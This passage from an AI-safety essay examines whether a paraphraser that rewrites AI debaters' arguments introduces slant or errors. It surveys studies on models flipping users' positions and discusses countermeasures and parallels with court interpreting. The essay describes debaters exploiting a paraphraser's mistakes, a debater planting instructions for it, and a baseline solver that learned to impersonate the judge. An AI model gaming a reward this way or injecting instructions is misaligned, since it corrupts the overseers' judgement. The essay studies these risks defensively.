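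A formula from Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, makes the difference between these effects clearer. They use it to study how AI editing of posts could shift opinion across a social network. Let $x$ be how strongly a text supports a claim, from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). The rewrite then has the position

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu,$$

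where $m$ is the weight the rewrite gives to the original position and $\nu$ is the position that the paraphraser leaves unchanged. The table applies this to the claim that corrosion caused the collapse, with invented numbers and $m = 0.8$.

| Paraphraser | Corrosion side (originally 0.90) | Truck side (originally 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls toward the middle, $\nu = 0.5$ | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Pulls toward corrosion, $\nu = 0.8$ | 0.88 | 0.24 |

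The first paraphraser weakens both sides by 0.08. The second weakens the corrosion side by 0.02 and the truck side by 0.14, although it applies the same rule to both. If the truck side restated its case from the rewritten transcript each time, its position would reach 0.44 after three rewrites, which is close to neutral. Real models are less regular, and the changes that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured were not linear.

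### Student essays on self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revise the same arguments. The researchers used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions: revise the essay generally, make only minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay or expand it. They then converted every draft into a numerical representation of its meaning, to measure how far and in which direction each revision had moved the essay's meaning.

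The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded the essays, but the essays also moved when the models were told to edit minimally or correct the grammar.

A shift in a common direction doesn't prove that the paraphraser slants arguments, because a house style is supposed to move every turn the same way and these representations can reflect formal wording as well as content. Even when making minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

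Changed conclusions are better evidence of such a pull. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages". In a debate, this edit would have made the student concede a point to the opponent.

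Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' revisions drifted toward supporting self-driving cars. But they base this on reading examples, and they did not design the study to link the drift to the models' own opinions. The models were also revising rather than paraphrasing, often with comments on how to improve the essay, and a model told that an essay needs better evidence has to change its content. The comments don't fully explain the changes, because students given the same comments made smaller changes, and the models' emotional wording shifted even more without comments. Still, a paraphraser instructed to keep every claim should do better than these models.

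In a separate experiment in the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. The proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who relied on the model heavily than among people without access. The participants chose how much to use the model, so people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. The model also wrote much of the text from scratch. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a paraphraser would treat a debater who has already taken a side.

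### Slant when models edit opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the paraphraser's task. Nine models from five families rewrote short texts written by people for and against 13 contested topics, either by improving a social media post or by turning an argument into one. The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored how far each original and rewrite favoured the topic.

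The table shows how often the rewrite argued for the opposite side from the original, for two of the nine models. A paraphraser that treated both sides alike would switch sides at similar rates in both directions.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
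| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| School uniforms | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

These rates are probably much higher than a debate paraphraser's would be. The prompts asked for posts that were improved, more polished or more engaging, which encourages a model to add enthusiasm. Many of the posts were also sarcastic. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a model rewrote it as a sincere appeal for climate action. The position in a 100-word debate turn would usually be clearer.

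The classifiers also make mistakes. They matched the human labels about 82% of the time on feminism, and may misclassify a model's upbeat prose as support. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to adopt various ideological viewpoints, the measured slant moved in the expected direction, so the classifiers were detecting real differences in position.

To see whether the slant followed the models' opinions, the researchers had each model write a statement about each topic and scored it. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the average direction of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation. On atheism the relationship reversed: the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to push other people's posts against it. A developer therefore can't predict a paraphraser's slant just by asking for its opinions.

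A positive tone may be another cause. Huber and Niklaus point out that models tend to write more positively than people, which could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. That would fit the results for feminism and nuclear energy but not the death penalty, where all nine models turned support into opposition far more often than the reverse. In a debate between a solver and a critic, a positive tone would mostly hurt the critic, whose job is to object.

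The paraphraser's instructions can also introduce slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, the explanations supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers traced this mainly to the prompt's guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a developer could easily write a house style with a similar effect and not notice.

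### Slant when models summarise news

Models reduce political slant more often than they add it when they summarise news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined 41,331 summaries of US news articles by the AI features of three web browsers. The summaries were more neutral than the originals for about 31% of ideologically slanted articles, and added a slant to only 2.6% of neutral ones.

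The pull toward neutral was uneven, however. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans and 22.6% of those hostile to them. For articles about Democrats, the two rates were almost the same, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the Republican gap may come from the articles rather than the browsers, because writers may express praise and criticism differently. A summary can drop a glowing adjective more easily than a reported scandal. Ruling this out would require favourable and hostile articles written in the same way.

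Other studies of summaries also found a pull toward the middle. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models systematically framed news in a centrist way. The models also tended to rate the original articles as centrist, so a developer who uses a model to measure slant may underestimate it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that older models changed the framing of 14.5% to 34.5% of the texts they summarised. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

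The task therefore seems to matter as much as the model. Telling a model to make a post engaging strengthened the opinions in it, while summarising mostly weakened them. A neutral house style is closer in tone to a news summary, so the more likely danger in a debate is that it weakens both sides' arguments, and one side's more than the other's.

### Belief and certainty

Belem and colleagues tested directly whether a model's beliefs explain how it changes the certainty expressed in a scientific finding when rewriting it. For each finding, they measured whether the model supported or opposed it and how strongly, then compared this with $\delta$, the change in expressed certainty.

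The study found no meaningful link between how much a model believed a claim and how much certainty it added when paraphrasing it. Kendall's tau, which compares claims two at a time, was about −0.1. Leaving ties aside, this means that models added more certainty to the claim they believed more in roughly 45% of pairs, and less in 55%. The first figure would have been well above half if the models had been strengthening what they believed and weakening what they doubted.

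This is good evidence against a strong effect of belief on certainty for scientific findings. It also makes it less likely that the general rise in certainty reflects the models' agreement with the findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may instead have learned the conventions of a type of writing, such as the confident tone of science journalism. Such a convention would affect two debaters similarly if they hedged about equally.

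But the test could have missed other kinds of bias. Models probably accept most published findings or have no firm view of them, so the data may have included few claims that the models firmly rejected. Measurements of certainty are noisy, which makes weak links hard to detect. The test also covered only certainty, and a paraphraser can weaken an argument by making a reason vaguer or dropping it, without making the argument sound less certain.

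The result is compatible with the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured which side a text took on contested public questions, while Belem and colleagues measured how certain a text sounded about research findings. The two studies suggest that a paraphraser is more likely to slant a debate about ethics or politics than one about a mathematical proof. Neither study used opposing arguments of equal strength.

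### A test with matched arguments

A debate designer could run such a test before using a paraphraser.

1. Write pairs of arguments for opposite answers to the same question, with equally many reasons and equally strong hedges.
2. In a separate session, ask the paraphraser several times which answer it accepts, and discard questions on which it keeps changing its answer.
3. Have it rewrite both arguments in the house style.
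4. Have people or another model compare the certainty of each original and its rewrite blind, as Belem and colleagues did, and score the change from −2 (the rewrite is clearly less certain) to +2 (clearly more certain).
5. Subtract the average change for rejected answers from the average change for accepted ones.

The result is the paraphraser's tilt:

$$T = \bar{\delta}_{\text{accepted}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{rejected}}.$$

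A paraphraser that makes every argument sound more confident by the same amount has a tilt of zero, because the equal increases cancel out. Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Question | Change for the accepted answer | Change for the rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

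The tilt is 1, a full step on the scale, but the average change across all eight arguments is zero, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss it. Four questions are too few to trust this estimate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3. With 40 questions and the same spread of differences, the interval would narrow to about 0.7 to 1.3.

The designer should test many questions that the paraphraser gets wrong. On easy questions, the paraphraser's answer is usually correct, so a tilt toward that answer would seem harmless or even raise the judge's accuracy. On the hard questions that debate is meant for, the paraphraser may be wrong, and the opposing debater can't rebut an opinion that appears only in the paraphraser's wording.

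It would also be sensible to check that the test can detect a tilt. Following Tsirtsis and colleagues, the designer could instruct the paraphraser to favour one side and see whether $T$ changes. If it doesn't, a result of zero under the normal instructions is only weak evidence that the paraphraser is neutral.

Besides measuring certainty, the designer could count how many of each side's reasons survive rewriting. The most useful test would be to have the judge decide each pair of arguments before and after rewriting. If the accepted answer wins 50% of the time with the originals and 58% with the rewrites, the paraphraser is affecting verdicts, even if the certainty scores don't change.

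It would help to have human readers measure certainty too, because a model that measures it may share the paraphraser's opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) shows that human rating can work on a large scale. In its main study, 10,017 readers rated about 10,000 opinion paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. A test of one paraphraser would need far fewer readers.

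### Several paraphrasers

If one paraphraser leans toward corrosion and another toward the truck, using both should partly cancel out their slants. The developer could choose a paraphraser at random for each debate, or have several rewrite the same debate and combine the judge's verdicts. The same paraphraser must rewrite both sides within any one version of a debate, because otherwise the side with the more favourable or more fluent paraphraser would gain an advantage.

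How much this helps depends on how similar the slants are. Suppose each paraphraser's tilt is the sum of a shared part $s$ and an individual part that varies independently from one model to another, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average tilt of $k$ paraphrasers then has

$$\text{mean } s, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

If $s = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, going from one paraphraser to four halves the individual part from 0.6 to 0.3 but leaves the shared part at 0.4.

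The evidence suggests that model families can share a large part of their slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar slants across families, and suggest that the models may have learned them from largely the same internet data. All nine models flipped texts in the same direction on feminism, gun control and the death penalty. The direction varied between models on school uniforms, where the slant was mostly small. Mixing families would therefore have helped least on the topics where slant was worst. Models from three companies also moved the essays on self-driving cars in the same direction.

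Results on summaries are more encouraging. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles and measured the leaning of their summaries. Llama 3 models leaned moderately to the right, while smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, so a mixture of the two might have been more balanced. But the largest Qwen2.5 model leaned centre-right, so models from different families can lean the same way. A developer would have to run the matched-argument test on each model and choose a set whose tilts offset each other.

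The judge may share the paraphraser's slant. It already tends to favour arguments it agrees with, and a paraphraser with the same slant would add to their advantage. A paraphraser with the opposite slant would be safer than one chosen only for its fluency.

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than adding models. When Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Gemma increasingly conservative viewpoints, its slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. A developer could adjust the prompt this way until the matched-argument test showed a tilt near zero. But a viewpoint that works for abortion might introduce a tilt on gun control, so the developer would need to repeat the test for every kind of question in the debates.

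## What happens when debaters are more capable than the paraphraser

Even an unbiased paraphraser can misstate an argument it does not understand. The risk grows with the gap in ability between the paraphraser and the debaters, which is likely to be wide. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) point out in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that developers usually trust a model because they think it is too weak to hide bad aims from their tests. The models that developers trust most may therefore be older or smaller than the ones they want to train.

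Debate is meant for models stronger than their overseers. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for each generation of models to judge the training of the next, and a paraphraser would probably come from the judge's generation or an earlier one. A copy of the debater would follow the argument better, but developers could not rule out that it would bias the rewrite, which is why they wanted a separate trusted model.

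A weak paraphraser can do harm even when the judge is equally weak, because a judge can often test a claim that it could not have restated. In the debate about the tree, the judge only had to try $n=3$ in the critic's formula. If the judge doesn't follow a difficult step at first, the debaters can explain it again in the next round, provided it is still in the transcript.

A paraphraser weaker than the judge is harder to defend, because it might garble arguments that the judge could have used. When Carro and colleagues gave model judges no prior belief, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. The accuracy of another capable judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

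### How an honest paraphraser garbles an argument

Suppose that in another bridge debate, one side blames hydrogen for a cracked hanger and the other blames ordinary corrosion. The first side writes this invented turn:

The new north hanger cracked because its steel was stronger than the old hanger's. The acid bath before galvanizing drove hydrogen into the metal, and hydrogen makes high-strength steel brittle while barely affecting ordinary steel. The hanger could carry a heavy load, but it could not stop a small crack from spreading.

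A paraphraser that knows little about steel might produce this:

> The new north hanger cracked although its steel was stronger than the old hanger's. The acid bath before galvanizing corroded and weakened the metal. The hanger could carry a heavy load, but it had a small crack.

The paraphraser has "corrected" a true but surprising claim by changing "because" to "although". It has also replaced hydrogen embrittlement with the more familiar process of corrosion and lost the distinction between strength and toughness. The rewrite now supports the opponent's explanation.

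This paraphraser would be much less likely to distort the corrosion side's case, because the ideas in it are common in most models' training data. Each additional difficult step in an argument also gives the paraphraser another chance to make a mistake. If each step has a 95% chance of being paraphrased correctly, a two-step argument comes through intact 90% of the time and an eight-step argument only 66%. The same is true of a convoluted false argument, but when the truth is surprising and the false answer seems obvious, the errors mostly hurt the honest side.

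### Weaker models rewriting stronger models' work

Prasanna and colleagues ran the closest experiment, although they wanted to train a model rather than judge a debate. They told Qwen3-30B to have a favourite animal and had it write solutions to olympiad problems and answers to ordinary chat questions, then removed every answer that mentioned the animal. Llama-3.3-70B, which is weaker at mathematics than Qwen, paraphrased the rest in one of three ways, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama on the paraphrases. They measured the copy's mathematical accuracy and how often it named the same favourite animal, a preference it could only have picked up from hidden traces in the text.

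| What the weaker model paraphrased | Accuracy after training | Named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 34% |
| Only the questions | 78% | 22% |
| Answers, in chunks of about 1,400 characters | 73% | 11% |
| Answers, each as a whole | 53% | 5% |

The method that removed the most traces of the original author also lost the most useful content. When Llama paraphrased long solutions as a whole, it often shortened them greatly and failed to preserve their content. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing also overwrote some of the stronger model's ways of reasoning.

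The study did not try a stronger paraphraser, so some of the loss might occur however capable the paraphraser is. It also measured the loss indirectly, through a student's accuracy after training. A 100-word debate turn is shorter than one chunk, so it is less prone to this loss than a full mathematical solution, which a developer could divide before paraphrasing.

Rewriting can preserve more when the rewriter is as capable as the author and has trained for the task. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one Llama model to solve school mathematics problems. They trained another of the same size, the "translator", to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller model could check them. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and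 easy to check reached only 22.3% accuracy. This supports separating the two jobs instead of making debaters write plainly themselves. But Kim and Lee compared only the final answers, so a translation could count as faithful even if it changed the reasoning, which is what the opponent attacks in a debate.

Strong models also paraphrase easy material well. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 reworded 400 ordinary chat answers using as few of the original words as possible, and a checking model flagged only nine as possibly changed in meaning. Results with smaller models are worse. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on exam questions after the questions were paraphrased. Some of that drop may reflect accurate paraphrases whose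 new wording confused the answering models, rather than errors in paraphrasing.

### Whether a larger paraphraser helps

Among very small models, size greatly affects how often a summary contains content its source does not support. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared two Llama models on three collections of texts.

| Texts summarised | Unfaithful summaries, 1 billion parameters | Unfaithful summaries, 8 billion parameters |
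|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN and Daily Mail) | 64% | 17% |
| Chat conversations | 83% | 30% |
| BBC news articles, in one sentence | 70% | 25% |

Among larger models, extra size helps less consistently. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test on German public-sector texts, models with more than 70 billion parameters had an average faithfulness score of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for those with 20 billion or fewer. But the small models' scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.81, so the best of them matched the large models' average. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that larger models did not necessarily write better short summaries of scientific papers. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, the model with more parameters was worse at mathematics. Developers therefore have to test each paraphraser on the subject it will be used for.

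Small models seem to fall further behind large ones in faithfulness when the material is unfamiliar. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn short data records into sentences and scored their faithfulness from 1 to 5. In English, small models averaged 4.70 and large ones 4.97. In Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, small models averaged 1.43 and large ones 4.85. The score also penalised answers in the wrong language, so it exaggerates how many facts the small models lost. Still, the results suggest that a test on easy debate turns could make a weak paraphraser look almost as good as a strong one.

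These experiments show that weaker models make more mistakes on the same text, but none of them tested whether a model could restate an argument beyond its ability. It is reasonable to expect weaker models to make more mistakes on difficult arguments too, but the size of the effect in a debate is unknown.

### Claims that the paraphraser does not believe

More capable models may be worse paraphrasers in one respect, because they have firmer beliefs to impose on a text. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of an institutional report. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. Models then summarised both. A faithful model should summarise both equally well, so the researchers measured the gap between the two faithfulness rates.

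Every model had a gap, which was 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version of Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries of sensitive documents. Claude Sonnet more often refused to summarise them, which would at least alert the developer.

The gap varied widely by subject. When the open-weight models answered a question about each document instead of summarising it, the gap averaged 30.6 points for health, science and social topics on which safety training discourages false or biased claims, 9.5 points for factual and mathematical claims, and 0.5 points for subjective claims.

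Correcting disbelieved claims may help when they are false or harmful, as most were in this study. But a debater stronger than the paraphraser will sometimes be right where the paraphraser is wrong. When Claude reasoned step by step before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents whose claims it should have accepted. Zahraei and colleagues explain that it had become suspicious of correct but counterintuitive claims as well. Letting a paraphraser think longer may therefore make this problem worse.

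Kochelka and colleagues found a much weaker effect. When they changed facts in their data records, such as the date of a battle, faithfulness fell by only 0.05 on the five-point scale. A different model judge, which agreed less well with human scores, put the fall at 0.18. The models did sometimes override the data. Llama 4 Scout, for example, restored the real date of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, when the record gave 2013. By contrast, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that models that corrected a false claim on its own often left it uncorrected when it came up within a routine task.

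These results are compatible if a model overrides a text mainly when it is confident and the subject is sensitive. Kochelka and colleagues used obscure local facts that the models knew little about. If this explanation is right, a paraphraser would interfere less in a debate about a proof than in one about a vaccine. It might still misread the proof, but from lack of understanding rather than disagreement.

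In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, instructing models to be faithful raised overall faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points but lowered it for five of fifteen models. Gemma 3 12B was one of the five, partly because the instructions banned the separate disclaimers it had been adding to otherwise accurate summaries. The researchers counted summaries with these disclaimers as faithful, but in a debate they would not be, because a paraphraser that adds its own disagreement is arguing for the other side.

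### What training through the paraphraser rewards

If the paraphraser is in place during training, the debater no longer learns to write what impresses the judge. It learns to write what impresses the judge after paraphrasing. Let $F(a)$ be a perfectly faithful rewrite of turn $a$ in the house style. The debater's reward is then

$$J(P(a)) = J(F(a)) + \big[J(P(a)) - J(F(a))\big].$$

The first term is the score this judge would give the turn if the paraphraser made no errors, including any errors the judge makes. The bracket is what the debater gains or loses from the paraphraser's errors. Random errors mostly average out, but if a certain style of writing regularly makes the bracket positive, training will reinforce that style, just as it reinforced the habits that fooled the judge in the DeepMind runs. This can happen even if the debater doesn't know that the paraphraser exists.

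This pressure could have three results. The first, a welcome one, is that debaters write more clearly. A debater gets less reward when its complicated sentences come out garbled, so it has a reason to state each step explicitly and use terms consistently. Any competent paraphraser would preserve such writing equally well because it is clear. When Kim and Lee trained their translator against a small checking model, its solutions similarly became shorter and more structured in general. But a debater may also abandon a correct argument that the paraphraser cannot follow and choose a weaker one that it can.

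The second possibility is that a debater writes text that the paraphraser predictably strengthens, for example by dropping hedges or completing an argument. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) checked 400 paraphrased questions and found that the meaning rarely changed, but it gives an example in which the paraphraser did a subtraction, turning "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" into "the remaining 3". If a paraphraser filled in a step that a solver had skipped, the judge would credit the solver with reasoning it never supplied, and the critic's fair objection to the gap would look mistaken.

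The third is text that tries to give the paraphraser instructions. A language model receives both its developer's instructions and the debater's turn as text, and it may confuse the two. The solver in the DeepMind baseline learned to impersonate the judge, so training can evidently find text that exploits another model's role. If the paraphraser followed a debater's instructions, the damage could be worse than a dropped hedge, because it might change anything in the turn and the judge would see only neutral prose. However, the developer still has the original turn, where such instructions should be easier to notice than a slight change of emphasis.

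### Countermeasures during training

The simplest precaution is to have the paraphraser treat each debater's turn strictly as data. The developer marks where the turn begins and ends, and tells the paraphraser to reword everything inside and follow no instructions it contains. The paraphraser also gets no tools and can only return text. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on the paraphraser reliably following the rule, which a weaker model may not do. Even a paraphraser that follows the rule can strengthen an argument by mistake. Nobody appears to have tested this precaution in a debate.

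Choosing a paraphraser at random for each debate, as a developer might do to offset slant, also reduces the reward for exploiting any one of them. With $k$ paraphrasers chosen at random, the debater's expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(P_i(a)).$$

If a turn gains 0.2 from an error that only one of four paraphrasers makes, the average gain across the four is 0.05, but it stays at 0.2 if they all make the error. Choosing one paraphraser at random needs no extra model calls, but the developer must find several trusted paraphrasers and test each one. Using all of them in every debate would multiply the model calls needed for rewriting and judging.

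Experiments on combining model judges suggest that shared errors are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth only about two or three independent ones, and that adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit. *SLMJury* (2026) combined small models in groups of three, and the best group reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. It gives the relation behind this. Where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, averaging $k$ judges reduces the variance of those errors as much as averaging

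$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. Paraphrasers could do better or worse than judges, and nobody has measured it. If they are all weaker than the debaters, they will probably fail on many of the same difficult steps.

A developer could also update the paraphraser during training, so that the debater does not train against a fixed one. Kim and Lee similarly retrained their checking model on deliberately misleading solutions, and in the second round the model that wrote those solutions took longer to find convincing ones. Updating makes the paraphraser harder to trust, though, because training gives it incentives of its own. Kim and Lee rewarded their translator partly for convincing the checker. A debate paraphraser with that reward would become another advocate, so the developer should reward it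 only for fidelity, which requires a reliable measure of fidelity.

### Countermeasures outside training

A paraphraser that never takes part in training can show whether the debaters have learned to exploit the others. The developer runs the debater against a fixed opponent, once with a paraphraser from training and once with the reserved one, both before and after training. These are invented win rates:

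| | Training paraphraser | Reserved paraphraser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| After training | 70% | 58% | 12 points |

The difference has grown by 10 points, which suggests that much of the debater's apparent improvement depends on one paraphraser's errors. The comparison before training is needed because one paraphraser may work better for this debater from the start. The test requires little beyond running the extra debates and keeping one good paraphraser out of training. But it cannot reveal errors that both paraphrasers share, and it stops being informative if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the difference disappears. No published debate experiment appears to have used this test, though it seems the most informative of these measures for the effort involved.

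The developer could avoid the problem by rewriting only at evaluation. The debater would then never be rewarded for exploiting the paraphraser's errors, so it would have no reason to learn to do so. Of the countermeasures, only this one has had a fairly direct test outside debate. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting answers to remove their style eliminated most of the score gained from learned style changes, but also lowered the scores of ordinary answers. That result is little evidence about a debater trained with the rewriting in place, which could adapt to it.

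Rewriting only at evaluation also loses most of the paraphraser's intended benefit, because the judge would still read the original prose during training and the debater could still learn to win through tone and formatting. The method is more suitable for developers who want a fairer comparison of finished models than for those who want to use debate to train them. Even then, choosing among many models by their scores on rewritten arguments would favour any that happened to benefit from the paraphraser's mistakes.

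Letting debaters approve their rewrites helps mainly with accidental errors. A capable debater can notice more reliably than the paraphraser that "because" has become "although", and correcting it adds one exchange per turn. But a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to report an error in its favour, so the opponent would also need to see the original turn and have the right to object. Nobody appears to have tested this in a debate that uses a paraphraser.

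## What court interpreting, blind review and house styles show

Courts rely on interpreters when a witness speaks a language the jury doesn't understand. Academic reviewers often judge papers without knowing who wrote them, and publishers edit many writers' work into one house style. Court interpreting is the closest of these practices to paraphrasing a debater's arguments, and researchers have tested how it affects jurors.

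### What interpreters do to testimony

The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* draws on 114 hours of recordings from American courts. She found that Spanish-English interpreters made questions and answers harsher or softer than the originals, mostly without realising it. One witness said in Spanish that a house was small, and the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house." The added "well" made a plain answer sound hesitant.

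In *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Sandra Hale reviews this work along with her own. She compared 1,379 answers from 17 Australian court cases with their English interpretations. The interpretations contained more hesitations and grammatical errors than the originals, but fewer hedges, repetitions and filler words. Some interpreters regularly made witnesses sound less sure, some regularly made them sound more sure, and others followed no pattern. In an earlier paper on Spanish-English proceedings, *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?* (2002), Hale concluded that interpreters tend to get the content right but constantly alter the style.

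Interpreters have different habits, so their effects may partly cancel out across a court system. But if a developer used one paraphraser for thousands of debates, the same tendencies would affect every debate.

Interpreters also change lawyers' questions. One lawyer said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter asked in Spanish whether the witness had made a report, which turned a challenge into a request for information. In a study of 1,957 questions, Hale found that interpreters dropped endings like "did you not" 52% of the time. Sometimes this was the right choice, because adding a Spanish ending would have copied the sentence more fully but turned a sarcastic question into a sincere one.

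Another of Hale's examples resembles what a house style would do. A man told his daughter, who was interpreting for him, to call the other party an idiot. She instead said, "My father won't accept your offer," which kept his decision and removed the insult. He reprimanded her, but a debate judge would lose nothing useful if an argument were rewritten this way.

### How the changes affect jurors

Berk-Seligson played Spanish testimony in which the witness hedged a lot to mock jurors, people who act as jurors in an experiment. Each juror heard one of two English interpretations, only one of which kept the hedges. Jurors who heard this more faithful version rated the witness significantly more negatively than those who heard the other.

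When the interpreter kept a witness's polite words, jurors found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, concludes that an interpreter can influence jurors' impressions just by changing how polite a witness sounds. The Open University's *Remaining impartial* summarises related findings that jurors thought better of witnesses whose interpreters used more formal English than the original Spanish, and generally thought worse of those whose interpreters used the passive voice.

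These ratings can carry over into verdicts. *Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000) varied whether a prosecution witness hedged and hesitated. Jurors found the hesitant witness less credible and convicted the defendant less often. The verdicts did not depend on whether the witness testified in English or through an interpreter.

Hale's own experiment is the most useful for judging whether an intermediary can be neutral. She took testimony from four witnesses and compared jurors' reactions to four versions of it:

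- the original Spanish, which she played to Spanish speakers
- the court interpreter's English version
- a polished English version without hesitations, hedges or fillers
- a faithful English version that copied the style of the Spanish as closely as possible

The polished version earned the witnesses significantly higher ratings for credibility, competence and intelligence than any other. Three of the four court interpreters had also raised their witness's ratings, and the fourth lowered them. The faithful version produced almost the same ratings as the original Spanish.

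An intermediary can therefore leave listeners' reactions nearly unchanged, at least when someone prepares the wording carefully in advance. Hale notes that the experiment needs repeating with larger samples and other languages. It also tested a different kind of neutrality from the one a paraphraser aims for. In the notation used earlier, a court wants

$$J(P(a)) \approx J(a),$$

so that the jury reacts as if it had understood the witness directly. A debate designer wants $J(P(a)) = J(P(a'))$ whenever $a$ and $a'$ make the same argument in different styles. If the judge reacts differently to $a$ and $a'$, no intermediary can achieve both.

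Court interpreting differs from debate in other ways too. Polishing one witness's testimony is unfair to witnesses who speak for themselves, whereas a paraphraser polishes both sides of a debate. A witness's hesitation may also indicate how well they remember events. A debater whose side was assigned by the developer has no such memories, and its assured tone is poor evidence that its side is right. The experiments also measured jurors' reactions but not the accuracy of their verdicts, so they can't show whether polishing testimony makes verdicts better or worse.

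### Rules against improving the speaker

Court rules for interpreters forbid most of what a house style requires. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* requires interpreters to preserve "the level of language used" and bars them from altering, omitting or adding anything. The Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) bars them, for example, from turning "No" into "No, Your Honor", simplifying a lawyer's formal question, or converting metric measurements. The table compares some of these rules with a likely house style for debate.

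| Feature of the original | Court interpreter in Washington | Neutral house style for debate |
|---|---|---|
| "Well", "to be honest" and other fillers | Keep | Remove |
| False starts and repeated words | Keep, as clues to certainty | Remove |
| Swearing | Keep, with equal force | Remove |
| Formal or informal wording | Keep | Make uniform |
| "I think", "probably" | Never add or remove | Keep wherever they limit a claim |
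| An answer that avoids the question | Interpret it as given | Keep it, and perhaps note that the question is unanswered |

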